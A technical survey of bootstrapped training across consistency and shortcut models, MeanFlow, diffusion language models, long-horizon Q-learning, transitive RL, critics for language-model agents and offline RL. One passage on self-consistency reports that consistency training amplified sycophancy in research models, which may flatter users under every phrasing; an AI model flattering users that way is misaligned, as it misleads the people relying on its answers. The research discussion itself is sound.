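A consistency model outputs c_skip times its input plus c_out times the output of an ordinary network F. At the lowest noise level, c_skip is 1 and c_out is 0, so the model returns its input unchanged whatever its weights are. This boundary condition is the same for every input, so the model has to learn about real images from the paths it trains on. Consistency distillation gets neighbouring points on a path by running a pretrained diffusion model for one step. Consistency training instead adds the same noise pattern to a real image in two slightly different amounts.

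In both cases the output at the noisier point moves toward the output at the cleaner one, which comes from a target network. This copy is a running average of the weights, updated a little at every step:

w⁻ ← μ w⁻ + (1 − μ) w

Song and colleagues took the name "target network" from deep reinforcement learning and found that the averaging and the stopped gradient could greatly stabilise training. They also proved that if the distillation loss reaches zero and the network is reasonably smooth, its error shrinks to zero as the steps between neighbouring noise levels get smaller.

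Outside that limit, the value of the loss means little. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues warn in a conference poster that the values are "not useful for model comparison" and that only their gradients are useful. The loss depends on the distance between the two points, and a poor function that barely varies has a low loss. Low Bellman errors are misleading for a similar reason.

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with real ones. A lower FID is better. On the small images of CIFAR-10, one-step generation scored 3.55 with distillation and 8.70 with consistency training, while a good diffusion model scored 2.04 in 35 steps.

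### The same training as a Bellman equation

Wang, Geng and Li (2024), in *Stable Consistency Tuning*, show that the resemblance to temporal-difference learning is exact. The state is a noisy image with its noise level. The reward is the (suitably scaled) change from one denoising step, and the value h is the total change still to come:

h(x, t) = reward + h(x′, t′)

There is no discount. The two training methods differ only in how they estimate the reward. Distillation uses a pretrained model, which gives steady targets but passes on that model's mistakes. Consistency training uses the one real image that produced the noisy input. This estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot because many images could have produced the same input.

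This view also explains why step size is hard to choose. Shorter steps make each reward more accurate, but they lengthen the chain of bootstrapped estimates between pure noise and the clean image, and errors can build up along it until training fails. Song and colleagues therefore started with few noise levels and added more during training. Wang and colleagues used a smoother schedule and reduced the noise in the rewards by averaging over several candidate images, weighted by how likely each was to have produced the input. They reached a one-step FID of 2.42 on 64 × 64 ImageNet, compared with 13.0 for consistency training in 2023, although the systems differ in other ways too.

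### Building long steps from short ones

Using fewer links also limits the build-up. *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models* (2024) gives the network the step size d as an extra input. The network outputs a velocity, and the step moves the image by d times that velocity. A single step of size 2d should land where two steps of size d land, so its velocity should be the average of theirs. If the two smaller steps have velocities of 4 and 2, the target for the larger step is 3.

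Any constant velocity passes this test, including zero, which leaves the noise unchanged. The shortcut loss therefore adds a flow-matching term, which trains the smallest steps on the direction from a noise sample to a real image. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes flow matching as anchoring the smallest steps and self-consistency as extending their accuracy to larger ones.

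If the smallest step is 1/128 of a full step, seven doublings reach the full step. If each regression misses its target by up to 0.01, the errors add up to at most 0.07 over seven regressions, but could reach 1.27 over 127. These totals leave out the further error that arises because a mistake in the first half-step also moves the point where the second one starts. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) describes later work, Shortcut-CSL, which aims to control the gap between the few-step model and the underlying flow over time. In that analysis, the shortcut loss is only a momentary approximation of a cumulative objective.

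Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, removed the separate doubling steps. Their criticism of earlier consistency models is that the constraint applies to the network's behaviour, without a known quantity for the network to match. Their MeanFlow method therefore starts from the average velocity u between two times r and t, which is well defined before any network exists. By definition, (t − r) × u is the total displacement, and differentiating it with respect to t gives the velocity v at that instant. Rearranged, this becomes

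u = v − (t − r) × du/dt

For example, if a point's speed at time τ is 2τ, its average speed from 0 to t is t, and the formula gives 2t − t × 1 = t. In training, v comes from a real image and a noise sample, and du/dt comes from the network itself, with the gradient stopped. To generate an image, the trained network predicts the average velocity over the whole interval and subtracts it from the noise.

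In an ablation on a smaller model, setting r equal to t in every sample reduced the loss to ordinary flow matching, and the one-step samples were essentially noise, with an FID of 329. Using different times in 25% of the samples lowered the FID to 61. Using them in every sample still gave 67, because v is part of every target, so training always depends on the real data.

Seven months later, Geng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Mean Flows*, identified a weakness: the target depends on the network, so this is not ordinary regression. Moving one term across shows that the error can be written in two ways:

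u − [ v − (t − r) × du/dt ] = [ u + (t − r) × du/dt ] − v

The target on the right is just v. The two losses are identical, but the second form exposes a problem. The original method computes du/dt along the direction between one noise sample and one image, when it should use the average direction of all the paths through that point. On samples whose two times differ, the original loss was very noisy and did not fall during training. Using the network's own estimate of the average direction stabilised the loss. It still depends on the network's estimates, but they are now in the prediction instead of the target.

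The table lists scores for class-conditional ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256.

| Method | Network evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Improved consistency training | 1 | 34.24 |
| Shortcut model | 1 | 10.60 |
| MeanFlow | 1 | 3.43 |
| Pixel MeanFlow | 1 | 2.22 |
| Improved MeanFlow | 1 | 1.72 |
| W-Flow | 1 | 1.29 |
| SiT, a standard flow model | 500 | 2.06 |

Improved MeanFlow also changed the architecture and the way the model follows class labels, so the better loss accounts for only part of the gain over MeanFlow. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) covers the pixel version, which works without the compressed image representation that the others use. Self-consistency works well for one-step generation, but the method with the best score, W-Flow, uses a different principle. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) introduced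 W-Flow, which, unlike Improved MeanFlow, trains with a pretrained feature encoder.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in over many steps, often one step per token. *CDLM* (Kim, Xu et al., 2026) uses consistency to cut the number of steps. A student model predicts the remaining blanks from a partly filled text, and the target is its own prediction after the current block of 32 tokens is complete. The later state contains more information, and the loss is lowest when the earlier prediction equals the average of the later ones. This is the same temporal-consistency condition, applied to blanks instead of a class label.

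Two other terms accompany it, one that trains the model to copy the predictions of a slower teacher model and one that trains it on real text. Kim and colleagues tested combinations of the three terms on Dream, a model with 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval.

| Weight on teacher | Weight on consistency | Weight on real text | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
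| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 73.2 | 42.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 74.1 | 42.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 75.1 | 45.7 |

Without the teacher, the model collapsed. The loss still included the real-text term, but at a hundredth of the weight of the consistency term, which was too little to prevent collapse. So a loss can include outside information and still allow collapse. With the teacher, the consistency term added only one or two points on GSM8K and up to three on HumanEval.

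The complete method made Dream and a second model, LLaDA, 3.6 to 14.5 times faster, partly because it also let them reuse earlier computation. Accuracy mostly held up, but Dream's score fell from 38.0 to 32.4 on the harder MATH benchmark, and LLaDA's fell from 77.1 to 73.9 on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues attribute both drops mainly to limited training data. The original Dream scored only 41.8 on GSM8K when forced to use 48 steps, while the trained version scored 78.8 with about 44.

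Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *AURORA-LM*, add a consistency loss to a language model that generates text by removing noise from continuous representations. Ordinary training gives the model real text with noise added, but during generation it works on the results of its own earlier steps, so errors build up as each inconsistent estimate shifts the next input. The loss takes one step using the model's own prediction and compares the predictions before and after that step. A slowly updated copy of the weights makes the later prediction. The main loss term is still flow matching on clean data, which Liang and colleagues say "anchors" the predictions.

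### What fixes the solution in each case

In all these methods the agreement condition has unwanted solutions, and outside information excludes them.

| Method | What has to agree | What fixes the solution | Also consistent without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | A state's value and the next state's | Rewards | Zero everywhere |
| Temporal-consistency loss | A prediction and the average of the next ones | The label of the complete text | The same probabilities for every text |
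| Consistency model | Outputs along one path | Clean images map to themselves | One image for every input |
| Shortcut model | One long step and two short ones | Real images, at the smallest step | Any constant velocity |
| MeanFlow | Average velocity and its rate of change | Real images, in every target | Zero velocity |
| CDLM | Guesses before and after more blanks are filled | Teacher predictions and real text | The same guess in every context |

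The methods also differ in how many links this information has to pass through. With λ = 0, the label of a 200-token review reaches the first token's prediction through the predictions at the other 199 tokens. At λ = 0.98, the average look-ahead is about 49 tokens, so four or five links are enough. A shortcut model needs seven doublings. The consistency-distillation setting that worked best on CIFAR-10 had 18 noise levels, or 17 links.

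Excluding constant outputs is not always enough. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency in general, including across inputs with no order in time. They define a function that scores groups of answers to related questions, giving 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if not. To test for sycophancy, for example, one can ask the same question twice with different hints about the user's opinion and check that the answers match, but a model that gives the same answer to every question also passes this test.

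When two statements contradict each other, the model's answers must contradict each other too. A model that calls every statement true breaks this rule, but one that calls the true statement in each pair false and the false one true satisfies it as well as a model that gets every pair right. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining the consistency score with an ordinary loss on ground-truth data or rewards "to prevent trivial solutions". Training can impose consistency as a strict constraint, add a penalty for inconsistency, or pull the model toward the nearest consistent distribution.

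Consistency alone also doesn't determine which answer should change when two disagree. TD always corrects the earlier estimate, but two phrasings of a question have no such order. Pres and colleagues note that consistency training has amplified sycophancy in some models that researchers built to study it. A likely reason is that a model that flatters the user under only one phrasing can become consistent by flattering under both.

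## How errors accumulate over long horizons

A network with complete data and enough capacity to represent the true values can still end up with large value errors. No regression fits its targets exactly, and with bootstrapping these errors add up, because the target for each state includes the estimate for the next state and that estimate's error.

Suppose an episode lasts 512 steps, there is no discount, and every regression overestimates its target by b. With one-step targets, the estimate one step from the end is b too high. The estimate before it bootstraps from that value and adds another b, so it is 2b too high. By the start of the episode, the error is 512b. With 64-step targets, the first state bootstraps from the state 64 steps later, and so on, so only 512/64 = 8 regressions lie between the start and the outcome, and the error at the start is 8b.

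Errors with random signs partly cancel. If they are independent and typically of size b, they add up over 512 steps to about √512 × b, or 22.6b, with one-step targets and 2.8b with 64-step targets. A discount of 0.99 would cap the total from a constant bias of b at 100b, but rewards several hundred steps away would then count for almost nothing. Seohong Park suggests in the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that this build-up of bias is the main reason people almost never use discounts above 0.999.

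### What longer targets cost

An n-step target includes the rewards of n logged steps, and the logged actions may be worse than those the learned policy would take. In the chain with the extra state s0 and an exit at s1 that pays 0.5, Q-learning's one-step target gives s0 its best value, 0.729. If the logged agent took the exit, a two-step target gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and more logs of the same behaviour don't change this.

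Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, put both effects into one approximate formula for the squared value error at the start of an undiscounted episode:

squared error ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

H is the horizon, L is the mean squared error of the fit to the n-step targets, and A is the average advantage of the logged actions. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the policy's usual choice, so a mistake has a negative advantage. The first term assumes that the fitting errors have random signs.

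With H = 512 and L = 0.01, one-step targets give a squared error of 5.12, or a typical error of about 2.3. With 64-step targets the first term falls to 0.08, but the second term cancels that gain once A reaches about −0.0045. In a task where every step has a reward of −1, that is roughly one wasted step in 225, and few real logs have so few wasted steps.

### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured how errors accumulate in a task where they knew the true values. The task, a combination lock, is a row of H states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the first state, with the roles assigned at random in each state. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so it has to learn all H correct actions.

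One experiment compared deep Q-networks trained with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered every state and action evenly. The correct Q-function is the same for both learners. Their TD errors were similar, but the one-step learner had much larger value errors, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Within an episode, the value error grew with the distance from the end, as the sum predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates helped little or not at all.

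The gap between Bellman error and value error appears here too, but missing data cannot explain it. However, the test favoured the 64-step learner, because the logged segments followed the correct actions after their first step, which makes the second term in the formula zero. When Xu and colleagues corrupted the data in a version of the same lock, n-step learning failed.

### A billion transitions

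Park and colleagues then used four simulated robotics tasks: moving a set of cubes with a robot arm, two versions of a button puzzle called Lights Out, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties where they could. For example, they gave the agents the exact state instead of camera images, and they left out evaluation goals that might require generalising beyond the data.

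None of four standard methods solved all the tasks with the full billion transitions, and all four failed completely on the cube tasks. Success rates often levelled off far below 100%. Park and colleagues enlarged the networks of one method, SAC+BC, by up to 35 times. The largest had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. Larger networks improved results on some tasks, but they mastered none of the hard ones and sometimes did worse. The data probably didn't cause these failures, since the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted policy.

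Shortening the horizon by switching SAC+BC to n-step targets, with the same network, substantially improved results on many of the tasks. It also raised the performance level at which more data stopped helping.

On the cube tasks, however, errors in learned values cannot explain every failure, because one of the four failing methods, flow behavioural cloning, only imitates the data and learns no values. Park and colleagues argue that the policy also has a horizon problem, because the right action for a distant goal depends on everything in between. Splitting the imitation policy into a high-level policy that picks a subgoal and a low-level policy that tries to reach it produced some successes.

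SHARSA shortens both the value horizon and the policy horizon. A high-level policy trained by imitation proposes several subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. A value function trained with n-step SARSA updates picks the best of them, and a low-level policy, also trained by imitation, carries it out. SHARSA and a variant that also uses values to choose the low-level actions were the only methods with non-trivial results on all four tasks.

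Park and colleagues acknowledge several limits. No method mastered all four tasks, and SHARSA's results did not always improve with more data. Two levels of hierarchy reduce the number of bootstrapped links only by a constant factor, so errors accumulate again at longer horizons. The n-step methods also assume that short stretches of the data are close to optimal. No experiment can rule out that one-step learning would work with a much larger network and a very low learning rate.

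### Longer links without the bias

Later methods try to keep the long links without copying the logged agent's mistakes. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a logged action only if the network values that action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from a model of the data. Otherwise the target bootstraps there. In the chain, the exit is worth less than walking on, so the target for s0 stops at s1 and comes out at 0.729. In their experiments, most targets still ended after one or a few steps, but the method beat both one-step and fixed n-step learning on long tasks. Its performance depends on how well the network ranks actions.

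*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) uses the logged return as a lower bound on value. If an agent took the exit and its return was 0.45, s0 is worth at least 0.45, so the bound is correct and does no harm. The loss penalises the network only when its values violate such inequalities. The inequalities hold on average but not for every sample, so randomness in the environment introduces a separate bias when a lucky return sets the bound too high.

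A third approach treats a short sequence of actions as a single decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) trains Q-functions that value whole sequences, so the logged rewards come from exactly the decision being evaluated, and each update still moves value back several steps. However, an agent committed to a sequence cannot react to what happens partway through, whereas the logged agent may have been able to. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) analyses the resulting bias and gives conditions under which these updates are preferable to n-step returns. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) examines whether a learned model of the environment could replace long chains of TD updates, a question Park and colleagues left open. Its model predicts the result of a whole sequence at once, so it runs on its own output fewer times and can produce imagined rollouts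 of more than 100 steps.

### Combining two halves

All of these methods reduce the number of links by some factor. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make that number grow only with the logarithm of the horizon. It applies to tasks where the agent must reach a given goal state in as few steps as possible. If the environment is deterministic and the shortest route from state s to goal g takes d steps, the optimal value V(s, g) is γᵈ.

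Going from s to g by way of some third state w cannot be shorter than the shortest route. This is the triangle inequality, and because distances are exponents here, adding them means multiplying values:

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

V(s, g) equals V(s, w)V(w, g) when w lies on a shortest route from s to g, so the update sets V(s, g) to the largest such product over all w. As the boundary condition, a state has value 1 for itself and γ for any state one step away. One round then gives correct values for distances up to 2, and the next for distances up to 4. A distance of 512 takes nine rounds, compared with 511 for one-step updates.

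Doubling the distance at each round takes fewer rounds than one-step updates, but it does not necessarily reduce error. Suppose every regression adds b steps to the estimated distance. An estimate for 2k steps then contains the errors of two k-step estimates plus its own b, so the total at 512 steps is 511b, the same as with one-step updates. Doubling reduces error when short distances are estimated more accurately than long ones. If each regression is off by 1% of the distance, the error after nine rounds is about 9%. Transitive RL gives short segments more weight in the loss because all the longer estimates depend on them.

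The maximum over w is risky with a neural network because it selects whichever intermediate state the network overvalues most. Transitive RL therefore takes w only from the logged trajectory that connects s to g. It also replaces the maximum with expectile regression, an asymmetric loss that penalises estimates below the target more than estimates above it. Earlier methods built on the same inequality mostly scored zero on the long robotics tasks.

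The table gives average success rates in percent on three of those tasks, each with a billion transitions.

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| 4×5 button puzzle | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| 4×6 button puzzle | 13 | 37 | 51 |

Monte Carlo learning matched Transitive RL in the maze and did better than one-step TD on every task. An n-step method with the best n for each task also matched Transitive RL. Transitive RL's practical advantage is having no n to tune.

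### A lucky teleporter

The update assumes a deterministic world. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, show what happens without that assumption. In their example, the only action in state s leads to A or to B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With a discount of 0.99, the true value of s is

½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938

The log contains a step from s to A, so the boundary condition assigns that step a value of 0.99, as if the agent could choose to land in A. Multiplying by 0.99 for the last step gives 0.980, the value of a goal two steps away. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, in general, the update converges to the value of the luckiest route through the data when the values are stored in a table. More data does not fix this. The values are perfectly consistent with one another, but the boundary condition is wrong.

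The inequality still holds when outcomes are random. The correct value of reaching A from s is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and 0.495 × 0.99 = 0.490 is below 0.938. But this gap means that correcting the boundary condition would not be enough. The update uses only the best single route, which has a value of 0.490 because the agent gets to take it only half the time. The true value combines both routes, as a one-step TD target does by averaging over the next states, which gives 0.99 × (½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.99¹⁰) = 0.938.

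Transitive RL has a second fault because it takes w only from the trajectory that connects the two states. If no trajectory in the data contains s and later g, the pair never gets a target, and its value is whatever the network happens to output. For example, if one trajectory goes from P to Q and another from Q to R, the original update could combine them at Q, but the restricted version never trains the value of reaching R from P.

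GTRL (grounded transitive RL) fixes both problems by bringing back one-step TD. Half of the goals in each training batch come from the whole dataset, and each gets the target γ × Q(s′, a′, g), where a′ is the logged action at s′. This target needs only one transition and a goal, so every pair of states can have one. When s and g share a trajectory, GTRL also computes the product and uses the larger target.

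GTRL also corrects a bias in how training picks goals. When a goal comes from later in the same trajectory, it was reached after the outcome that occurred, so lucky transitions are paired too often with goals that they made easy to reach. GTRL weights each such example by the average value over possible outcomes, divided by the value after the actual outcome. In the teleporter example, a trajectory that went through A gets a weight of 0.938/0.980 = 0.96, and one that went through B gets 0.938/0.895 = 1.05.

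GTRL's values remain somewhat optimistic because it keeps the asymmetric loss for goals on the same trajectory, with a weight of 0.7 on underestimates and 0.3 on overestimates. Given equally many targets of 0.980 and 0.895, that loss is minimized at 0.955, above their mean of 0.938.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested GTRL on 19 simulated tasks. Four have random teleporters, and five are "stitching" tasks, whose data consist of short trajectories that the agent must join. The other ten are standard deterministic tasks. The numbers are average success rates in percent.

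| Tasks | Transitive RL | Best other method | GTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | 32.5 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| Stitching | 9.8 | 24.8 | 35.2 |
| Standard | 55.2 | 53.5 | 72.7 |

The method also improved success on deterministic tasks, where the teleporter problem does not arise. When goals were not drawn from the whole dataset, success on these tasks fell by up to 60.6 points, which suggests that the missing targets were the larger problem in practice. However, pairs of states that share no trajectory are trained only with one-step updates, so errors can again build up over every step between them. The weights also come from the network's own values, so they share the errors in those values.

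### Critics for language-model agents

Language-model agents that shop on simulated websites or carry out household tasks in text face a similar difficulty. They often take dozens of steps and typically get a single reward at the end. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, uses a second network called a critic to estimate the return the agent can expect from each state. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount, the critic estimates the probability that the current policy will succeed. PPO reinforces actions that raise this estimate, so the critic has to estimate small differences between nearby states accurately.

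Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well a PPO critic estimates value and ranks actions at different distances from the end of a task. They stopped agents partway through tasks in ALFWorld, a text version of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. At each stopping point they sampled several possible actions, ran each one to the end several times, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as their average results. The critic's estimates became less accurate as the remaining horizon grew, and its ranking of actions deteriorated even more. For the third of decisions furthest from the end, the ranking was close to chance.

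The test does not isolate the cause. Bootstrapped errors may contribute, but a single action far from the end also changes the chance of success by less. The critic therefore has a smaller difference to detect, and the sampled results are a noisier check.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this in ALFWorld. Across 195 pairs of actions with different estimated success rates, the critic ranked 57% correctly, and the median gap between the two values it assigned was 0.008. It ranked 53% of pairs correctly when the gap was in the lower half and 71% when it was in the top quarter. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three trial runs and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly. Three runs per action give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so some of the critic's apparent mistakes are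 probably errors in those estimates.

A critic this weak is still useful. When the agent sampled four actions at every step and took the one whose actual next state the critic valued most, it succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four. The critic is most reliable when its values differ a lot, and a wrong choice between two nearly equal actions usually does little harm. Gao and colleagues' training method, WM-PPO, therefore gives more weight to comparisons with large gaps, based on how often such gaps agreed with real outcomes earlier in training. It also uses a learned model to predict the next states, so the agent does not have to try every action. On ALFWorld, WM-PPO reached 87.5% success, compared with 63.5% for PPO.

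Liu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts whether the task will succeed. Its training target at every step is the final outcome, so it does not bootstrap. SCALE credits each action with a sum of the later changes in this prediction, weighted less the later they occur. SCALE raised success rates by up to 4.1 points over the strongest competing method. On BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions, the full method scored 51.75. Crediting each action with only the immediate change scored 39.75, worse than using no success credit (46.25). Differences between neighbouring predictions were apparently too noisy to use one at a time.

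Another option is to restart the agent from a saved point in the middle of a task and have it finish the task several times. The average result estimates the value at that point without bootstrapping. These branching rollouts take a lot of compute. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) allocates them to the points where one more run is expected to reduce the critic's error most, which depends on how far the critic's estimate is from the results so far and how much those results vary.

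They then average the critic's estimate with the results of the runs, counting the estimate as one observation. If the critic gives 0.8 and three runs from that point average 0.2, the refined value is (0.8 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.35. The refined values determine the credit for each stretch of the task, and the results of the runs become training targets for the critic.

Jiang and colleagues compared FOCUS with two methods that use no critic, giving each the same budget of generated text per training step. GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task, and VinePPO branches without choosing where to branch. With a 9-billion-parameter model, FOCUS answered 55.4% of the held-out questions on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step search, against 48.2% for GRPO and 46.6% for VinePPO. On DeonticBench, which asks for conclusions from statutes and case facts, FOCUS scored 56.5%, against 52.4% for GRPO and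 49.4% for VinePPO.

The 90% confidence intervals for the gains over GRPO are 2.4 to 12.1 points and 0.6 to 7.7 points. The intervals included zero on a third benchmark and with a 27-billion-parameter model on DeonticBench. Choosing where to branch seems to matter, because branching at random points with the same number of extra runs scored 52.7% on DeonticBench, about the same as GRPO. An existing rule that favours points where both success and failure are likely scored 55.9%, close to FOCUS.

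None of these long-task comparisons included PPO with an ordinary critic, so they do not show how much of the gain came from correcting the critic rather than from having one. Branching also requires an environment that can resume from a saved state, which a fixed dataset cannot provide.

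## Offline reinforcement learning and extrapolation error

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset, so the agent cannot try an action to find out its value. For example, a hospital may have years of treatment records but cannot let a learning algorithm experiment on patients. The restriction is a problem for Q-learning because its target contains a maximum over every action available in the next state, including actions that do not appear in the dataset.

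Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values a network gives to state-action pairs missing from the data. Bootstrapping then spreads these errors to other value estimates.

### How one wrong guess spreads

Suppose an agent moves from a start state to a fork without any reward, then takes the left, middle or right path, which ends the episode. The reward is 1 for left, 1.2 for middle and 0 for right. In 100 logged episodes, the agent went left 80 times, took the middle 20 times and never went right. With a discount of 0.9, the true optimal values are 1.2 at the fork and 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 at the start.

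A network trained on this log can learn the rewards for left and middle exactly, but its output for right depends only on how it generalises from those two. Suppose that output is 1.5 and is therefore the maximum at the fork. The agent then turns right and receives no reward. The target for the start becomes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is 0.27 too high even though the start appears in all 100 episodes. Part of that error would also pass to any state leading to the start.

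The Bellman equation holds on every logged transition, so the training loss is zero. No logged episode contains a right turn, so training never corrects the estimate of 1.5. An agent that could act would turn right once, receive nothing, and, with a step size of 0.5, lower its estimate to 0.75. It would then prefer the middle, and the value of the start would return to 1.08. Fujimoto and Meger point out that such overestimates can even help an agent that is still exploring, because they send it to places it knows little about.

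The maximum of a network's value estimates for unseen actions tends to be too high even if the network isn't optimistic on average, and the excess grows with the number of actions. Suppose the unseen actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The largest of 10 estimates is then about 0.77 on average, and the largest of 1,000 is about 1.62. A robot with several joints has far more than 1,000 distinguishable actions. Self-excitation can increase the error further, because raising a state's value toward an overestimate may also raise the overestimate.

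Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values of an altered problem. In this problem, the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the log, and any action missing from the log ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value estimate. At the fork, turning right would give a reward of 1.5. The learned values are coherent for the altered problem, but one of its boundary conditions is an arbitrary initial guess. Error also comes from small logs, whose frequencies differ from the real probabilities, and from neural networks, which fit the situations that are common in the log most closely.

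### Three datasets for one robot

Fujimoto and his co-authors tested offline training on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an algorithm called DDPG. Hopper's actions are continuous, so the algorithm cannot list them all and take the one with the highest Q-value. Instead, an actor network outputs an action, and a critic network estimates its Q-value. Training moves the actor toward actions with higher estimated Q-values. The researchers trained a new DDPG agent on each of three datasets without letting it act in the simulation.

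| Dataset | Where the data came from | What happened to the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All the transitions from another agent's million training steps, with strong random noise added to its actions | Its values were highly unstable and its performance suffered |
| Concurrent | The transitions another agent was gathering and learning from at the same time | It did much worse than the other agent in every trial |
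| Imitation | A million transitions from a fully trained agent | Its values diverged quickly and it failed to learn |

The concurrent result is the most striking because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data. The main difference was that only one of them chose the actions. When that agent's critic overrated an action, the agent tried it and the result went into the data. The other agent started from different weights and overrated different actions, which it could not try. Its value estimates diverged, while the first agent's stayed stable.

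The imitation dataset had the best behaviour but gave one of the worst results, because an expert's data cover a narrow range of actions and the new agent soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken. The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained existing algorithms on Atari games using data from a single policy, and they did worse than both that policy and an ordinary deep Q-network that learned by playing.

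### Inside and outside the range of the data

Some unseen actions are riskier than others. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) separates them by whether they fall inside the convex hull of the logged actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If drivers in the log steered at angles of 0.2 and 0.6, then 0.4 lies inside the hull even though nobody chose it, and 0.9 lies outside. The network has data on both sides of 0.4, but at 0.9 it can only continue the trend it found at the edge of the data. Because ReLU networks extrapolate almost linearly, a value that rises from 1 at an angle of 0.2 to 1.2 at 0.6 will be about 1.4 at the largest possible angle of 1, so the most extreme action gets the highest estimated value.

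The paper measured this by training critics only on logged actions, so that no unseen action entered any target, and then finding the action with the highest learned value in each state. On one Hopper dataset, the logged actions had an average size of 0.62 out of a maximum of 1, while the highest-valued actions averaged 0.95. Across four datasets of different kinds, the average for the highest-valued actions was between 0.95 and 0.99. Layer normalisation, which curbs divergence, barely changed this average, because limiting how high the values can go does not make them decrease for actions outside the data.

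PARS uses two techniques to make value estimates fall for actions far from the logged data. One of them is to multiply all rewards by a large constant while using layer normalisation. This multiplies every true value by the same constant, so the best action in each state stays the same, but the network has to represent larger differences between nearby actions. It therefore learns finer distinctions, and raising the value of a logged action raises the values of distant actions less.

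PARS also adds a penalty for actions that the agent could never take:

loss = (TD error)² + α [ Q(s, ã) − Q_min ]²

PARS trains the critic towards Q_min at the penalised action ã, which is 100 to 1,000 times beyond the limit of the robot's range. Q_min is the lowest possible value, the smallest reward divided by 1 − γ. With a smallest reward of −1 and a discount of 0.99, it is −100 before reward scaling. Training the critic to be very low far from the data tends to make it slope downwards from the edge of the data. The penalty does not contradict any equation that the critic should satisfy, because no Bellman equation applies to an impossible action. It can still interfere with the values of feasible actions through the shared weights, and PARS did worse when the penalised actions were close to the feasible range.

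### Staying near the data

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum over logged actions only:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over logged a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

At the fork, this compares 1 with 1.2 and ignores the 1.5, so the start gets its correct value of 1.08. The learned table satisfies the Bellman optimality equation restricted to logged actions. Fujimoto and Meger's paper proves that in a deterministic environment this gives the best policy that uses only logged actions, which is at least as good as the policy that gathered the data. The proof requires the log to contain every state that its transitions lead to, unless the episode ends there. The paper calls such a log "coherent", a meaning unrelated to coherent values.

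In continuous control, a state rarely occurs twice, so a policy restricted to logged actions must also be allowed actions similar to those in the log. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model to imitate the data. In each state, it samples n actions from this model, adjusts each by at most Φ using a second network, and takes the one with the highest Q. This is plain imitation when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow.

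BCQ also trains two Q-networks and uses a weighted combination of their estimates in the target:

r + γ max over i of [ λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂) ]

Both networks estimate the value of each sampled action aᵢ in the next state, and the target uses a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight λ on the smaller one. With λ = 0.75, estimates of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 0.75, while estimates of 1.25 and 1.15 average to 1.175. Networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so this weighting favors actions that are well represented in the data. It also makes the learned values slightly lower than the restricted optimality equation requires.

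BCQ matched or beat the agent that gathered the data on all three of the datasets above, and its values stayed stable. In a further test, BCQ learned from 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions, and it did much better than that expert. Imitation beat BCQ only when the data came from a clean expert. A version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed all the earlier algorithms in the Atari comparison.

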